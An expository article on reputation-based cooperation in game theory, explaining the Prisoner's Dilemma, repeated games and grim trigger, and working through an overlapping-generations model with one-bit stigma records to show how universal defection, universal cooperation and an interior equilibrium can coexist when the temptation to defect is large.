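# Multiple equilibria and equilibrium selection in reputation-based cooperation when the temptation to defect is large

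## What does a reputation have to do with cooperating, and what is a large temptation?

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, reputation-based cooperation means cooperation that people keep up because others will learn how they behaved. A trader who could get away with cheating a customer may still deal honestly, because the next customer would hear about the cheating. A good name is worth protecting if most people treat an honest trader well and cheat a known cheat, but if most would cheat the honest trader anyway, the trader might as well cheat too. Either situation can persist once people expect it, so there are multiple equilibria. The problem is worst when the gain from cheating is large, because a good name must then be worth a lot before anyone will protect it.

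### A single deal

The standard model of the conflict is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. A trade is a better example for discussing reputation. Suppose a supplier and a buyer have agreed on a deal. The supplier can ship good stock or rubbish, the buyer can pay or not, and each must decide before seeing what the other did. Dealing fairly counts as cooperating and cheating as defecting. The table gives the payoff of the player who chooses the row, and the other player faces the same table.

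| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

The temptation payoff b is what a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, and is larger than 1. The exploitation loss ℓ is what a player loses by cooperating against a defector. Like many others, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, write the temptation payoff as 1 + g, where g is the extra gain from defecting, so b = 1.5 means g = 0.5.

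Fixing two of the four payoffs at 1 and 0 is only a choice of units. A common set of payoffs, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, is 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 2 gives 2, 1, 0 and −0.5, so b = 2 and ℓ = 0.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on laboratory experiments and found that, once they accounted for g and ℓ, the original scale of the payoffs had no statistically significant effect on cooperation.

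The supplier does better by cheating whatever the buyer does, since b is more than 1 and 0 is more than −ℓ. The same is true for the buyer. Both therefore cheat and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had been fair.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) explains the idea in terms of an adviser who tells each player what to do, with everybody knowing the advice. The advice is self-enforcing only if nobody gains by ignoring it while the others follow it. Advising both players to deal fairly fails this test, because either player could get b instead of 1 by defecting.

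### The same partner again and again

If the supplier and the buyer keep dealing with each other, they are in a repeated game, in which the same players play the same game round after round. In the simplest version, they see everything that happened before. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the future counts. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ today, and a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth δ². We can also read δ as the probability that there will be another round, in which case a partnership lasts 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

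It matters that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both sides knew that the tenth deal was final, they would cheat in it, because no later deal would be at risk. They would then cheat in the ninth as well, since cooperating there could not change what happens in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal.

When a repeated game has no known end, a player can make future cooperation depend on present conduct. The bluntest way is grim trigger, a strategy in which the player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash described it in his comments on a draft of Flood's 1952 report.

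Suppose that the buyer plays grim trigger. A supplier who always cooperates earns 1 in every round, which is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A supplier who cheats in the first round earns b at once. From then on the buyer defects, the supplier's best reply is to defect as well, and every later round brings 0. The total is b. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ b, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − 1/b.

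Delaying the cheating does not help, because players face the same future in every round. The threshold 1 − 1/b is the critical discount factor, which Dal Bó and Fréchette write as g/(1 + g).

The first form of the condition means that the partnership must last at least b rounds on average. With b = 1.5 the critical discount factor is one third, which corresponds to an average of one and a half deals. With b = 3 it is two thirds, or three deals. A pair with δ = 1/2 can expect two deals. Lasting honesty is worth 2 to each of them, so cooperation is possible when b = 1.5 but not when b = 3. Whether a temptation is large thus depends on the future that a player stands to lose. With a fixed partner, no value of b is too large for players who are patient enough. At b = 10 they need a δ of at least 0.9, and the threshold approaches 1 as b grows but never reaches it.

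The buyer would carry out the threat to defect forever, even though doing so gives up all future gains from trade, because once each side expects the other to defect, defecting is the best reply. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the general form of this device to James Friedman. After any breach, the players return permanently to an equilibrium of the single game, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No other strategy could get less patient players to cooperate in every round, because grim trigger already punishes as harshly as the game allows.

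Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, however patient the players are. If the buyer always defects, whatever the supplier does, then each time the supplier cooperates she loses ℓ without changing how the buyer plays later. Her best reply is to defect in every round too, and the same reasoning applies to the buyer. With b = 3 and δ = 0.9, two players of grim trigger earn 10 each over the partnership and two permanent defectors earn 0, but neither defector can do better by changing strategy alone.

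The exploitation loss ℓ does not appear in the condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/b because the derivation assumes that the partner is playing grim trigger, and a cooperator never suffers the loss against such a partner. A player who is unsure about the partner has to consider ℓ as well. Risk dominance takes this uncertainty into account. Of two equilibrium strategies, the risk-dominant one is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to play either.

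In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium for δ below 1/2 is to defect in every round. At δ = 1/2, the threshold for b = 2, many more equilibria appear at once, including grim trigger. Their general result, the folk theorem, is that if players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces any combination of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a player can always secure 0 by defecting, so the theorem covers full cooperation, lopsided arrangements in which one side sometimes cheats, and almost everything between these and constant defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette recall that the economist Jean Tirole called this abundance "an embarrassment of riches".

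### Partners who change

Grim trigger works because the victim meets the cheat again. If the supplier sells to each buyer only once, a cheated buyer cannot punish the supplier, and each deal is a one-shot game with a single equilibrium. Punishment then has to come from other people. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the folk theorem to communities whose members change partners over time, where cheating one person brings sanctions from others.

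Such sanctions do not strictly require players to know each other's pasts. In what game theorists call contagion, a player who meets a cheat starts to cheat everybody, each new victim does the same, and defection eventually spreads back to whoever started it. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that this takes longer in a larger population, so for any given δ, cheating is the better choice once the population is big enough. Wolitzky also argues that contagion is fragile. When players are even slightly unsure what kind of people they are dealing with, a community needs sanctions aimed at the individual offender, which require information about who did what.

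Strangers can learn about each other's past behavior from a record. In Wolitzky's example of eBay, a buyer and a seller may live thousands of miles apart and trade only once, but a buyer who gets a bad deal can leave a bad rating that later customers see. Suppose that everyone can see whether a person has ever cheated a cooperator, and that everyone cooperates with those who have not and defects against those who have. Someone who cheats then earns b once and 0 from then on, the same payoffs as from cheating a grim-trigger partner. The condition for cooperation is therefore still δ ≥ 1 − 1/b, even though each person meets a series of strangers instead of one partner.

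Many working lives involve a more limited form of reputation. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) mentions a junior supplier who deals once with an established buyer. Some years later, the supplier is the established party and deals with a newcomer, who knows nothing of the earlier deal except, perhaps, a warning that the supplier once cheated a partner who had dealt fairly. The supplier gains b − 1 by cheating the first buyer, but loses later if the newcomer sees the warning and defects.

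Whether cheating hurts a junior supplier later depends on how newcomers behave. If they cooperate with established firms that have a clear record and defect against those with a warning, the junior has something to lose. If newcomers cheat every established firm, a clear record brings no benefit, and a junior who expects this will cheat too. Defection is therefore an equilibrium again, as permanent defection was between two fixed partners, but now the expectations of a whole population sustain it.

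The future is also much shorter than in the repeated game, which never ends. The supplier's record counts in only one later deal, so the same b is a stronger temptation. Li and Lukyanov, whose model gives each person exactly two encounters and a one-bit record, treat b above 2 as high temptation. At those values, the extra gain from cheating, b − 1, exceeds the entire payoff from one round of mutual cooperation.

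When the temptation to defect is large, mutual cooperation may not give the largest joint payoff. With b = 3 and ℓ = 0.5, a defector and the cooperator they exploit receive 2.5 in total, while two cooperators receive 2. Wolitzky, like many authors, excludes such cases by requiring that b be less than 2 + ℓ. Li and Lukyanov require only that b exceed 1, so a high rate of cooperation in their model does not necessarily maximize the total payoff.

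### Types and equilibrium selection

People who deal with strangers are usually unsure what those strangers are like. Game theorists model this uncertainty using John Harsanyi's games, in which, as Econlib describes them, each player is one of several "types". A type consists of a set of preferences and beliefs about the other players' types. Each player's type is private information, which means that the player knows it and the others can only assign probabilities to it.

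Li and Lukyanov use the device twice. First, some players are honest, meaning they follow a fixed rule of cooperating with anyone whose record is clear and defecting against anyone with a stigma, the paper's word for the warning. The rest are strategic and choose whatever gives the higher expected payoff. Second, the strategic players differ in their exploitation loss ℓ, and each knows only their own. For example, a buyer cannot tell whether a small supplier could absorb an unpaid invoice or would go under.

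Uncertainty about a partner's type can make cooperation reasonable where it otherwise would not be. Even in a game with a known last round, a player who thinks the partner might be the sort who returns cooperation for cooperation has reason to cooperate until close to the end. In particular examples, assumptions about types also substantially reduce the number of equilibria, but they do not do so in general. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that varying the kind of unusual player assumed can reproduce the whole range of equilibria of the infinitely repeated game, however small the probability of meeting such a player. The choice of unusual type therefore in effect determines the outcome.

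Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which of several equilibria players will reach, or which one rational players should reach. Nash's argument for his equilibrium concept, which van Damme quotes, begins with the principle "that a rational prediction should be unique". If each player knows the other will play their part of an equilibrium, each has good reason to play their own part, but when a game has two equilibria, the argument does not determine which part they should play. Harsanyi and Selten's general theory, published in 1988, selects one equilibrium in every game, and risk dominance is one of its main elements.

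Economists have often assumed that players settle on an equilibrium that is best for them, and Wolitzky notes that this assumption is easy to overlook. When everyone sees everything, the patience that cooperation requires does not grow with the size of the group, but this holds only if the members coordinate on the cooperative equilibrium. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call the problem of how they would do so the "missing choreographer" problem. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that laboratory subjects often fail to coordinate even in pairs. In many of the experiments where cooperation was an equilibrium, a large fraction of subjects defected from the first round.

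## When is a clean record worth more than exploiting a partner today?

Whether people coordinate on honest dealing depends partly on how much a good reputation is worth. We can calculate this in Li and Lukyanov's model of the junior supplier, because each person has only two encounters and one bit of history. A strategic young player has to estimate the probability that a partner with a clear record is honest, since only an honest partner can be exploited, and the probability that the player's own clear record will bring cooperation later. Both probabilities depend on how many other strategic players cooperate.

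### Two encounters and one bit of memory

The model has two populations, A and B, each so large that no single person affects the averages. Everyone lives for two periods, young in the first and old in the second. In each period, every young player is paired at random with an old player from the other population, so everyone meets one partner when young and a different one when old. Economists call this an overlapping-generations game. "Young" and "old" can stand for career stages, as they do for the junior supplier.

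In each meeting, the two partners play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, choosing at the same time. Everybody starts life with a clear record. A player gets a stigma only by defecting against a partner who cooperates, so if both defect, both records stay clear. Only the offender's next partner sees the stigma, and that partner doesn't learn the offender's name or any other history. A stigma received in old age has no effect because the offender has no next partner.

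A fraction π of each population is honest, and these players follow the same fixed rule for treating clear and stigmatized partners in youth and in old age. Each strategic player has a private exploitation loss ℓ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and learns it before the first encounter. The temptation payoff b is the same for everyone.

*Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), which presents the first version of the model, explains that the private losses are included to avoid mixed strategies, in which players choose at random. If all strategic players had the same loss, they would all have to be exactly indifferent in an equilibrium where some cooperate and others defect. When losses differ, almost everyone has a definite best choice, and the fraction who cooperate follows from the distribution of losses.

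Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, distinguish first-order records, which depend only on what the player did, from second-order records, which also depend on what the partner did. A first-order record cannot distinguish someone who cheats a fair partner from someone who defects in self-defense. If Li and Lukyanov's stigma were first-order, an honest young player who defected against a known cheat, as the honest rule requires, would get the same mark as the cheat. Because their stigma is second-order, it goes only to people who defected against a cooperator.

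### Why strategic old players always defect

An old player has no later partner to impress, so the last encounter is a one-shot game, in which defecting pays more whatever the partner does. Every strategic old player therefore defects, including those who cooperated when young. (A player whose loss is exactly 0 would be indifferent against a defector, but the chance of drawing that value is zero.)

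An honest young player defects only against a partner with a stigma, who also defects, so only strategic players get a stigma. A young player who sees a stigma therefore expects the old partner to defect and does best to defect too, getting 0 instead of −ℓ and keeping a clear record.

This gives players a selfish reason to treat cheats differently, which some other models of reputation lack. In image scoring, people help those who have helped others. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, point out that a partner's image there has no effect on the helper's own future payoff, so someone who helps only the deserving must be indifferent between helping and not helping. In Li and Lukyanov's model, the old partner's record predicts what the partner is about to do, so a young player strictly prefers to defect against a stigmatized partner.

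*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) tested something close to the assumption that strategic people cooperate until the last encounter and then stop. In the main treatment, 30 fixed pairs played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moved first and the game continued after each round with probability 0.6. Before learning whether a round was the last, both players chose what to do if it was and if it was not. Second movers also chose a reply to each possible move of the first mover. Subjects cooperated 48% of the time when the game was to continue and 15% when it was to end.

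The drop came from second movers who planned to return cooperation while the game went on and defect in the last round whatever the first mover did. Reuben and Suetens call this reputation building, and it made up a third of the plans. Another 44% were to defect throughout, 6% were to return cooperation even in the last round, and just under 5% were to cooperate in every case. The payoffs correspond to b ≈ 2.57, for which the critical discount factor is 0.61, slightly above the probability of continuing. Players who were all known to care only about their own money therefore could not have kept cooperation going, so a reputation builder had to expect to meet some people who would reciprocate anyway. In Li and Lukyanov's model, honest players fill that role.

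The experiment also suggests that honest people may be scarce. When second movers knew that the first mover had cooperated and that the round was the last, they cooperated 21% of the time. Second movers who cooperated in that situation are the nearest counterpart to honest old players, and their share is well below the honest share of 0.6 in the example that follows.

### How likely is a clear partner to be honest?

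The only real decision left is whether a strategic young player cooperates with an old partner who has a clear record. Suppose these players cooperate if their exploitation loss is at most some cutoff x and defect otherwise, a rule that the payoffs below justify. Since losses are uniform on [0,1], a fraction x of these players cooperate.

Suppose b = 3, π = 0.6 and x = 0.5, and there are 1,000 old players. 600 are honest, and all have a clear record. The other 400 are strategic. When they were young, 60% of them, or 240, met an honest old partner, who cooperated. Half of the 240 had a loss above 0.5, defected and got a stigma. The remaining 160 met a strategic old partner, who defected, so they kept a clear record whatever they did. So 120 strategic players have a stigma and 280 have a clear record.

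In general a strategic player gets a stigma with probability π(1 − x), the chance of meeting an honest partner and having a loss above the cutoff. The probability of staying clear is 1 − π(1 − x) = 1 − π + πx. The fraction of all old players who are clear is then

m(x) = π + (1 − π)(1 − π + πx).

The first term counts the honest players and the second the strategic players who are still clear. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability after seeing evidence, gives the chance that a clear old player is honest:

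h(x) = π/m(x).

In the example, m = 0.88 and h = 0.6/0.88 ≈ 0.68. A clear record is therefore only modestly good news about a partner, since almost a third of partners with clear records will defect. The record excludes only strategic players who cheated an honest partner.

Li and Lukyanov's first version omitted this step. It assumed that a young player thinks a partner with a clear record is honest with probability π, as if the record carried no information about type. Players who understand how stigmas arise would not hold that belief, and the revised version replaces π with h(x). This correction changes the cutoff substantially (see the numbers below).

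### What a clear record earns

Now consider the same strategic player one period later, when old. If she has a stigma, honest and strategic young partners all defect against her, and she earns 0. If her record is clear, every honest young partner cooperates, and so does the fraction x of strategic ones. The chance of meeting cooperation is

q(x) = π + (1 − π)x,

which is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 in the example.

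She will defect in this last encounter, so a clear record brings her b with probability q and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of bq, or 2.4 in the example. By behaving well when young, she protects her chance to exploit somebody when old. Li and Lukyanov write in their first version that young players refrain from defecting "to preserve future opportunities for exploitation".

This motive differs from the one behind grim trigger, where a good reputation brings a stream of mutually beneficial deals. A strategic player in this model plans to cooperate for only one period and then exploit a young partner who trusts her clear record.

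### The choice in youth

The four combinations of her action and her partner's type give the following payoffs over both periods, with the example's numbers in brackets.

| | Old partner is honest and cooperates | Old partner is strategic and defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Young player cooperates** | 1 + bq (3.4) | −ℓ + bq (2.4 − ℓ) |
| **Young player defects** | b (3) | bq (2.4) |

If the partner is strategic, the partner defects. She then loses ℓ by cooperating and gains nothing, because defecting against a defector would also have left her record clear. Cooperating benefits her only if the partner is honest. In that case, she gets b now and nothing later if she defects, and 1 now and bq later if she cooperates.

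She does not know which case she is in, so she weights the columns by h and 1 − h. The expected payoff from cooperating is

h − (1 − h)ℓ + bq,

and the expected payoff from defecting is

hb + (1 − h)bq.

In the example, a player with loss ℓ gets about 3.08 − 0.32ℓ by cooperating and about 2.81 by defecting. A player with a loss of 0.5 cooperates, because that gives about 2.92. A player with a loss of 0.9 would get only 2.80 by cooperating, and so defects.

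Subtracting the payoff from defecting from the payoff from cooperating leaves

h(1 − b + bq) − (1 − h)ℓ.

This difference falls as ℓ rises, and ℓ is the only part of it that varies between strategic players. If cooperation is worthwhile for a player with a loss of 0.4, it is also worthwhile for every strategic player with a smaller loss. Strategic players therefore cooperate if their loss from a bad partner is below a cutoff, and defect otherwise. A small firm that an unpaid invoice would ruin may thus cheat an honest buyer as a precaution.

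The cutoff is the loss at which the difference is zero:

ℓ = [h/(1 − h)] × (1 − b + bq).

The first factor is the odds that a clear partner is honest, and the second is the gain from cooperating with an honest partner instead of exploiting them. In the example the odds are 600 to 280, or about 2.14, and the gain is 1 − 3 + 2.4 = 0.4, so the cutoff is about 0.86. Substituting the formula for h gives the best-response cutoff, which Li and Lukyanov call T(x):

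T(x) = π(1 − b + bq(x)) / [(1 − π)(1 − π + πx)].

If the formula gives a number below 0, the cutoff is 0 and every strategic young player defects. If it gives a number above 1, the cutoff is 1 and they all cooperate with a clear partner.

With the uncorrected belief from the first version, the odds would be 600 to 400, or 1.5, and the cutoff would be only 0.6. Ignoring the information in a clear record would therefore understate the willingness to cooperate by about 26 percentage points.

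T(x) is the best cutoff for young players if they expect others to use the cutoff x. In the example, they expect half of the strategic players to cooperate, but 86% of strategic players then want to, so the expectation is wrong and could not persist. In an equilibrium, the best cutoff must equal the expected one, T(x) = x, and more than one cutoff can satisfy this condition.

### The least cooperation that makes honesty pay

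A strategic young player cooperates only if the gain from cooperating with an honest partner is positive, since otherwise she would be paying for nothing in both columns of the table. The condition is 1 + bq > b, or

q > 1 − 1/b.

If this condition fails, no strategic player with a positive loss cooperates, no matter how sure she is that her partner is honest. When b = 3, the condition holds only if partners cooperate with a player who has a clear record more than two thirds of the time.

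The number 1 − 1/b is also the critical discount factor for two fixed partners who play grim trigger, because in both settings a player chooses between cheating now and cheating one round later. With a fixed partner, cheating now brings b, and cooperating once before cheating brings 1 + δb, where δ discounts the later gain for delay or the risk that the partnership ends. Waiting is better if δ is greater than 1 − 1/b. A young player in Li and Lukyanov's model gets 1 + qb from waiting, because the next partner is a stranger who cooperates only with probability q, so q takes the place of δ.

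The two discounts can also apply together. The main analysis counts payoffs in old age in full, but in an extension Li and Lukyanov multiply them by δ, and the condition becomes δq > 1 − 1/b. With b = 3, δq must exceed 2/3. If q = 0.8, a δ of 0.9 is high enough (δq = 0.72), but a δ of 0.8 is not (δq = 0.64). If every young player cooperates with a clear partner, q is 1 and the condition is the same as for a fixed partner. Li and Lukyanov warn against replacing b with δb throughout, because a player who exploits an honest partner gets b immediately, without a discount.

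In the example, honest players alone bring q to 0.6, just short of the required two thirds. If a share x of the strategic players also cooperate, q is 0.6 + 0.4x, which exceeds two thirds only if x is more than one sixth. A strategic young player who expects fewer than a sixth of the other strategic players to cooperate will therefore defect, even though most of the people she meets are honest.

### Two opposing effects of expected cooperation

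Suppose young players come to expect more cooperation from other strategic players, so that x rises. A clear record becomes more valuable because more young partners will cooperate with its owner in old age, which raises q and encourages cooperation. But a clear record also becomes less informative. When more strategic players behave well while young, more of them reach old age without a stigma, so more of the people with clear records are about to defect. This lowers h and makes cooperating riskier.

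If x rises from 0.5 to 0.55 in the example, q rises from 0.8 to 0.82, and the gain from cooperating with an honest partner rises from 0.4 to 0.46. The larger gain alone would raise the best-response cutoff from about 0.86 to 0.99. But the number of clear strategic players per 1,000 old players also rises, from 280 to 292, which lowers the odds of honesty from 2.14 to 2.05. The lower odds alone would reduce the cutoff from about 0.86 to 0.82. Together, the two changes raise it to about 0.95, so the record's greater value easily outweighs the weaker evidence of honesty it provides.

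The information effect is weak partly because h can vary only within a narrow range. With an honest share of 0.6, h ranges from 0.79, when no strategic young player cooperates, to 0.6, when all do, while the gain from cooperating with an honest partner goes from −0.2 to 1. Changes in h affect how many strategic players cooperate, but they cannot make cooperation worthwhile when this gain is negative.

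The two effects do not oppose each other in every model of stigma. In *Stigma and Self-Fulfilling Expectations of Criminality* (Rasmusen, 1995), workers decide whether to commit crimes, and employers see only convictions. In one version of the model, crime makes a worker less productive. Employers know that some workers without a conviction have offended, so they pay this group according to its average productivity. If courts convict half of all offenders and half of all workers offend, two thirds of the workers without a conviction are innocent. If only a tenth of workers offend, about 95% are. When fewer workers offend, a clean record is therefore more informative and earns a higher wage.

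The difference lies in what the record is evidence of. Rasmusen's employers want to know whether a worker has committed crimes, and a worker who hasn't is more productive. Li and Lukyanov's young players want to know whether an old partner is honest by nature, because a strategic player who behaved well once will still defect in old age. Rasmusen's other version is closer to Li and Lukyanov's model, since ability is fixed and low-ability workers always offend. As more high-ability workers also commit crimes, a conviction is weaker evidence of low ability. In Li and Lukyanov's model, a stigma keeps its meaning, but a clear record becomes less informative as behavior improves.

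The value effect outweighs the loss of information whenever the balance between them affects anyone's choice. T(x) rises with x if b(1 − π) is greater than π, and falls if it is smaller. In the example, b(1 − π) is 1.2 and π is 0.6, so T(x) rises. It falls only when honest players are very common, more than 75% of the population for b = 3. In that case its lowest value, at x = 1, is π/(1 − π), which is larger than b and therefore larger than 1. All strategic young players then cooperate with a clear partner whatever they expect of each other, so the loss of information changes nobody's choice.

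Raising the expected cutoff therefore never lowers the best-response cutoff. Game theorists call such actions strategic complements, meaning that each player finds an action more attractive the more others take it. A strategic player never meets other young players while she is young, so without reputation she would gain nothing from their cooperation. She benefits only because one of them will be her partner when she is old and will look at her record before deciding whether to cooperate.

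## Why can everyone defecting and everyone cooperating both be equilibria?

Li and Lukyanov look for cutoffs at which T(x) = x, so they consider only stationary equilibria, in which every generation uses the same cutoff. A young player can then predict how the next generation will treat her from how her own generation treats its elders.

We can find these cutoffs by trying different expectations and seeing what people would do. The table does this for the earlier example, with b = 3 and π = 0.6. Each row starts with the share x of strategic young players that people expect to cooperate with a clear partner. The last column is the odds multiplied by the gain, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

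| Expected share x | Chance q that a clear record brings cooperation | Odds that a clear partner is honest | Gain from cooperating with an honest partner | Share who then want to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3.75 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 3.26 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 2.88 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.239 | 0.70 | 2.76 | 0.09 | 0.239 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 2.59 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.14 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
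| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1 |

The first and last columns match in three rows, at 0, 0.239 and 1. If people expect a share of 0.2, only 0.12 want to cooperate, so the expectation was too high. If they expect 0.3, then 0.41 want to cooperate, so it was too low. The equilibria at 0 and 1 are corner equilibria because the cutoff is at an end of its range, and the one at 0.239 is interior. All three have the same payoffs, honest share and rule for giving out stigmas.

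### Why the expectation of defection confirms itself

Suppose a strategic young player expects every other strategic young player to defect. She meets an old partner who has a clear record and turns out to be honest. If she defects, she gets 3 now and nothing in old age. If she cooperates, she gets 1 now and keeps her record clear, but only the honest 60% of the next generation will cooperate with her, so the record is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Cooperating brings 2.8 in total and defecting brings 3, so she defects. Every other strategic young player reasons the same way, so they all defect, as she expected.

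When all strategic young players defect, 79% of old people with a clear record are honest, so a strategic young player has good reason to trust such a partner. She cheats anyway because she doubts that the young people she meets later will reward her good conduct.

Experience would not change her mind, because everyone in this equilibrium has correct beliefs. If her record is clear when she is old, 60% of young partners cooperate with her, as she predicted.

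A whole generation could not escape defection by acting together, either. Suppose all strategic players born in one year agree to cooperate with clear partners, and do so. The next generation still expects its successors to defect, so it faces the same choice between 3 and 2.8 and defects. When the cooperating generation is old, only the honest 60% cooperate with it, the same as without the agreement, and its members have given up 0.2 each time they met an honest partner. Cooperation is worthwhile for one generation only if it expects the next to cooperate, and the next must expect the same of the one after that.

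In general, everyone defecting is an equilibrium if the gain from cooperating with an honest partner is zero or less when only honest people reward a clear record. In that case q = π, and the condition is 1 − b + bπ ≤ 0, or

π ≤ 1 − 1/b.

The earlier threshold for q also applies to the share of honest players. If they make up more than 1 − 1/b of the population (two thirds when b = 3), they reward good conduct often enough on their own for some strategic players to cooperate, so universal defection cannot be an equilibrium.

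### Why the expectation of cooperation confirms itself

Now suppose the same player expects every strategic young player to cooperate with clear partners. Her own clear record then guarantees her cooperation in old age, which is worth 3 to her. Cheating an honest partner still gives her 3 now and nothing later, but cooperating gives her 1 now and 3 later, so she gains 1 by cooperating.

This gain is the same for every b. A cheat gets b now, while a cooperator gets 1 now and b later, so b cancels out. (The cancellation depends on counting old age in full. With a discount factor of 0.9 and b = 3, the gain would be 1 − 3 + 2.7 = 0.7, and it would shrink as b rose.)

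What could still put her off is the risk of meeting a strategic old partner, who will defect. Since nobody gets a stigma when all strategic players cooperate, a clear record contains no information, and the chance that a partner is honest is just π. She gains 1 with probability π and loses ℓ with probability 1 − π. Everyone cooperates if this is worthwhile even for the player with the largest possible loss, which is 1. That requires π ≥ 1 − π, or

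π ≥ 1/2.

The one half comes from the assumption that losses go up to 1, the same as the payoff from mutual cooperation. If the largest loss were 2, honest players would have to make up two thirds of the population. If it were 0.5, one third would be enough.

### Two communities with the same payoffs

Both corner equilibria exist if the honest share is at least 1/2 and at most 1 − 1/b, which is possible only if b is at least 2. The range is 0.5 to 0.6 for b = 2.5, 0.5 to 0.67 for b = 3, and 0.5 to 0.9 for b = 10. A larger temptation raises the upper limit, so universal defection becomes an equilibrium in populations with larger honest shares. Universal cooperation remains an equilibrium because its condition does not depend on b. With b = 10 and an honest share of 0.85, strategic players who expect each other to defect do better by defecting, since cheating an honest partner yields 10 and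 cooperating yields 1 + 8.5 = 9.5.

Two trading communities could therefore have the same proportion of naturally honest members and face the same temptation, yet junior suppliers who are not honest by nature would cheat in one and deal fairly in the other. An outsider who compared only payoffs and characters could not explain the difference.

Strategic players are better off in the cooperative community. In the example with b = 3 and π = 0.6, a strategic player in the defecting community meets an honest old partner 60% of the time and gets 3 in youth and nothing later. The other 40% of the time she gets nothing in youth but keeps a clear record, which is worth 1.8 in old age. Her expected total over both periods is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 2.52. In the cooperative community she gets 1 in youth from an honest partner or loses ℓ to a strategic one, and then gets 3 for certain in old age, so her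 expected total is 3.6 − 0.4ℓ. Even for the player with the largest loss, this is 3.2.

Economists call this situation a coordination failure. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, use the term for what they found when they looked for common features in several theories of unemployment. In some of these theories, an economy can get stuck at a low level of activity, although everyone would be better off at a higher one, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. In their general game, each player chooses a level of some action, such as effort. They show that if each player benefits when the others do more, all players prefer the equilibria with more of the action. Strategic players in Li and Lukyanov's model are in the same position, because each of them benefits when others are more willing to reward a clear record.

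This kind of trap can arise without records. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) finds both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium in a single Prisoner's Dilemma between two players, neither of whom knows how altruistic the other is.

### The quadratic equation

Trying out values of x, as in the table, might miss an equilibrium. To find them all, we can write out the condition T(x) = x with the formula for T(x) and q(x) = π + (1 − π)x:

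π[1 − b + bπ + b(1 − π)x] / [(1 − π)(1 − π + πx)] = x.

Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

π[1 − b(1 − π)] + bπ(1 − π)x = (1 − π)²x + π(1 − π)x².

If we collect everything on the left, this becomes

A + Bx − Cx² = 0,

where

- A = π[1 − b(1 − π)],
- B = (1 − π)[(1 + b)π − 1],
- C = π(1 − π).

The solutions are x = [B ± √(B² + 4AC)] / (2C), and any solution strictly between 0 and 1 is an interior equilibrium. The corners, x = 0 and x = 1, need separate checks because the best-response cutoff is 0 or 1 wherever the formula for T(x) gives a number outside that range.

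For b = 3 and π = 0.6, A is −0.12, B is 0.56 and C is 0.24. The expression under the root is 0.3136 − 0.1152 = 0.1984, and its square root is about 0.445. The solutions are

x = (0.56 − 0.445)/0.48 ≈ 0.239 and x = (0.56 + 0.445)/0.48 ≈ 2.09.

The second is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1, which leaves only 0.239. We can check this value by counting players. Out of 1,000 old players, 600 are honest and about 217 are strategic players with a clear record, so the odds that a player with a clear record is honest are 2.76. A clear record brings cooperation with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.239 ≈ 0.695, so the gain from cooperating with an honest partner is 1 − 3 + 3 × 0.695 ≈ 0.086. Multiplying 2.76 by 0.086 gives about 0.239 again.

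In this equilibrium, a strategic player whose loss is 0.1 cooperates with a clear partner and one whose loss is 0.4 cheats, although both have the same expectations about everyone else. About 24% of strategic young players cooperate, just enough to make a clear record worth protecting for them and for nobody else. A small shift in expectations would move people away from this equilibrium.

### Why there are exactly three equilibria when both corners exist

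We write G(x) = A + Bx − Cx² for the left-hand side of the quadratic. G has the same sign as T(x) − x, because we got it by multiplying that difference by a positive number. Where G is positive, more strategic players want to cooperate than people expected, and where it is negative, fewer do. Interior equilibria are the interior points where G equals zero.

The signs of G at x = 0 and x = 1 give the corner conditions. At x = 0, G equals A, which is negative if π is below 1 − 1/b. At x = 1, G equals 2π − 1, which is positive if π is above 1/2. When b > 2 and 1/2 < π < 1 − 1/b, G is therefore negative at x = 0 and positive at x = 1, so it must cross zero in between.

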